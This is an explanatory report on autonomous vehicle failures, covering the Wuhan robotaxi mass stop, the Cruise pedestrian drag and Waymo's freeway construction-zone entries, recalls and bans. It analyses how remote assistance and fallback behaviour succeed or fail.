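The cause has not been established beyond a suspected system failure, which could mean a fault in the cars' software, a central computer or the communications between them. Each would need a different repair. That description also leaves open whether the cars requested help and whether anyone could have answered. OECD's *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* omits the word "suspected", but AI software wrote that entry, so it adds no independent evidence. The stopping of 100 cars in one evening suggests a shared cause, since separate faults would be unlikely to stop so many at once.

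Whatever the cause, stopping was a poor fallback on an elevated road. A driver approaching at 80 kilometres per hour needs about 75 metres to stop, assuming 1.5 seconds to react and firm braking on a dry road. If a lorry ahead hides the stationary car and swerves at the last moment, the driver may not have enough room. Passengers who get out also have to walk through traffic.

A mass stop also overwhelms the people who recover the cars. If a crew takes 20 minutes to clear one car, it can clear six in two hours. Clearing 100 cars in that time would take 17 crews, even with no travel time between cars.

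Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as a safe fallback. A "level 4" car is one that can reach safety without a person taking over. A car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably lose that classification. Some of the waiting cars in San Francisco would probably have failed such a test too.

Moving can be worse than stopping. In October 2023, a pedestrian was trapped under a car belonging to Cruise, then a General Motors company, after a collision. Koopman writes that the car sent a crash alert to its remote centre but did not wait for a response. It had misdiagnosed the crash and tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

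A fleet therefore needs a different fallback for each situation. A warehouse robot that loses its connection in front of a fire exit should move slowly out of the way if its sensors show an empty floor, while a robot that may have hit someone should stay still until a person has looked underneath. These rules have to run on the robot because the connection may have failed.

According to Gioino, Beijing suspended new driverless permits nationwide a few weeks after the Wuhan stoppage. This kept companies from adding cars, starting tests or entering new cities. The suspension limited how large another mass stop could be, but did not change what the existing cars would do in one.

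### Freeway entries with no clear request for help

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo concluded that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both.

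In May, Elliot Slade was a passenger in a self-driving Waymo that tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones in a construction zone and sped up, according to his account in *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (Johns, 2026). A highway patrol car followed, with officers shouting at the Waymo to stop.

Waymo halted freeway driving, recalled the software in 3,871 cars and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also expanded what remote agents could do after a car entered a zone. That could help get the car out, but workers on foot may already be in danger by then.

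On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it. California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. A DMV spokesperson said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the new incidents came after the earlier restrictions and corrections.

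It is unclear whether the three cars requested help. Neither the DMV nor Waymo addressed this in the statements reported in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A request was unlikely in Phoenix, because a car that doesn't recognise a closure won't request help with it.

The evidence from May is less clear. SFist (2026) reports that Slade posted a second video showing that a remote operator took over the car before it entered the zone. "Took over" may mean only that an agent answered a question from the car, which is how Waymo's remote assistance normally works. If an agent did guide the car shortly before it reached the cones, the cause could have been the agent's wrong answer rather than the car's failure to ask for help. The request log would show whether the car asked and how the agent responded.

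Waymo issued two more recalls on 20 November, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of cars at 4,488. Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

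The car detected nothing wrong, so a lower threshold for asking for help would have made no difference. For planned closures, a better remedy is to give the car information that its sensors lack. Scott Moura, a transport researcher at Berkeley, told Johns that highway agencies already send construction data to exchanges that connect to vehicles. Using this data is like the warehouse supervisor closing aisle 9 on the map before other robots reach it. Crews sometimes move cones without updating the data, so the car still has to recognise closures on its own.

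### Four kinds of failure

| Failure | Case | What the evidence establishes | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot doesn't ask | Waymo on freeways | Probable in Phoenix, unclear in the Bay Area | Mark planned closures in advance |
| Too many robots ask | San Francisco | Waymo confirms the surge and the delays | Make one decision for the whole area |
| The person answers wrongly | Austin | Investigators confirm the wrong answer but not the reason | Ask separate questions and require a second answer |
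| The robot waits in a dangerous place | San Francisco and Wuhan | The stops are certain, the cause in Wuhan is not | Clear the junction or lane before waiting |

San Francisco appears twice because late answers would have mattered much less if the cars had waited somewhere harmless. In a related fault, the Cruise car sent an alert but moved before anyone could respond.

Correcting one kind of failure can cause another. If Waymo made its cars ask an agent about every cone, they would miss fewer closures but could send more requests than the agents can handle on a night with many roadworks. Its blackout update reduces requests but also gives agents fewer chances to catch a mistake. A company should therefore test a new rule against its busiest hour as well as the incident that prompted it.

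Workplace cases are harder to find. The nearest equivalent is from 2015, when a driverless forklift killed a dock coordinator. This failure was closer to the Cruise case than to the one in Austin, because the forklift moved without confirmation that the coordinator was clear, and no remote supervisor had given it a wrong answer.

### How often escalation succeeds

Since nobody reports correct answers, one incident is compatible with very different error rates. Suppose a company's agents answer 100,000 requests a week and one wrong answer becomes public in a year. The error rate was one in 5.2 million if that was the only mistake, but one in 5,200 if only one mistake in 1,000 becomes public.

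Some mistakes are also much easier to discover than others. The Austin bus had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms. If an agent had given the same wrong answer about a parked delivery van, probably nobody outside Waymo would have known. In San Francisco, the city identified 42 incidents and Waymo logged 1,593 long stops. Many of those stops may have obstructed nobody, but SFMTA warns that its records leave out many cases because its staff put emergency work before paperwork.

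Large totals, by contrast, can make failures look rarer than they are. SFist quotes Waymo as saying that its cars safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, the 13 freeway entries in April and May would be about one for every 29,000 zones over 38 days. But if most of the zones were roadworks on city streets, that ratio is little use for judging how the cars handle closed freeway lanes. Waymo would have to count freeway closures separately to measure that.

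These cases don't show whether people alone would have done better. Five human drivers also passed the bus in Austin, without asking anyone. Waymo features prominently here partly because it has a large fleet and American regulators require disclosures, which is not evidence that other companies handle requests better. Checking a random sample of ordinary requests would give a fairer measure.
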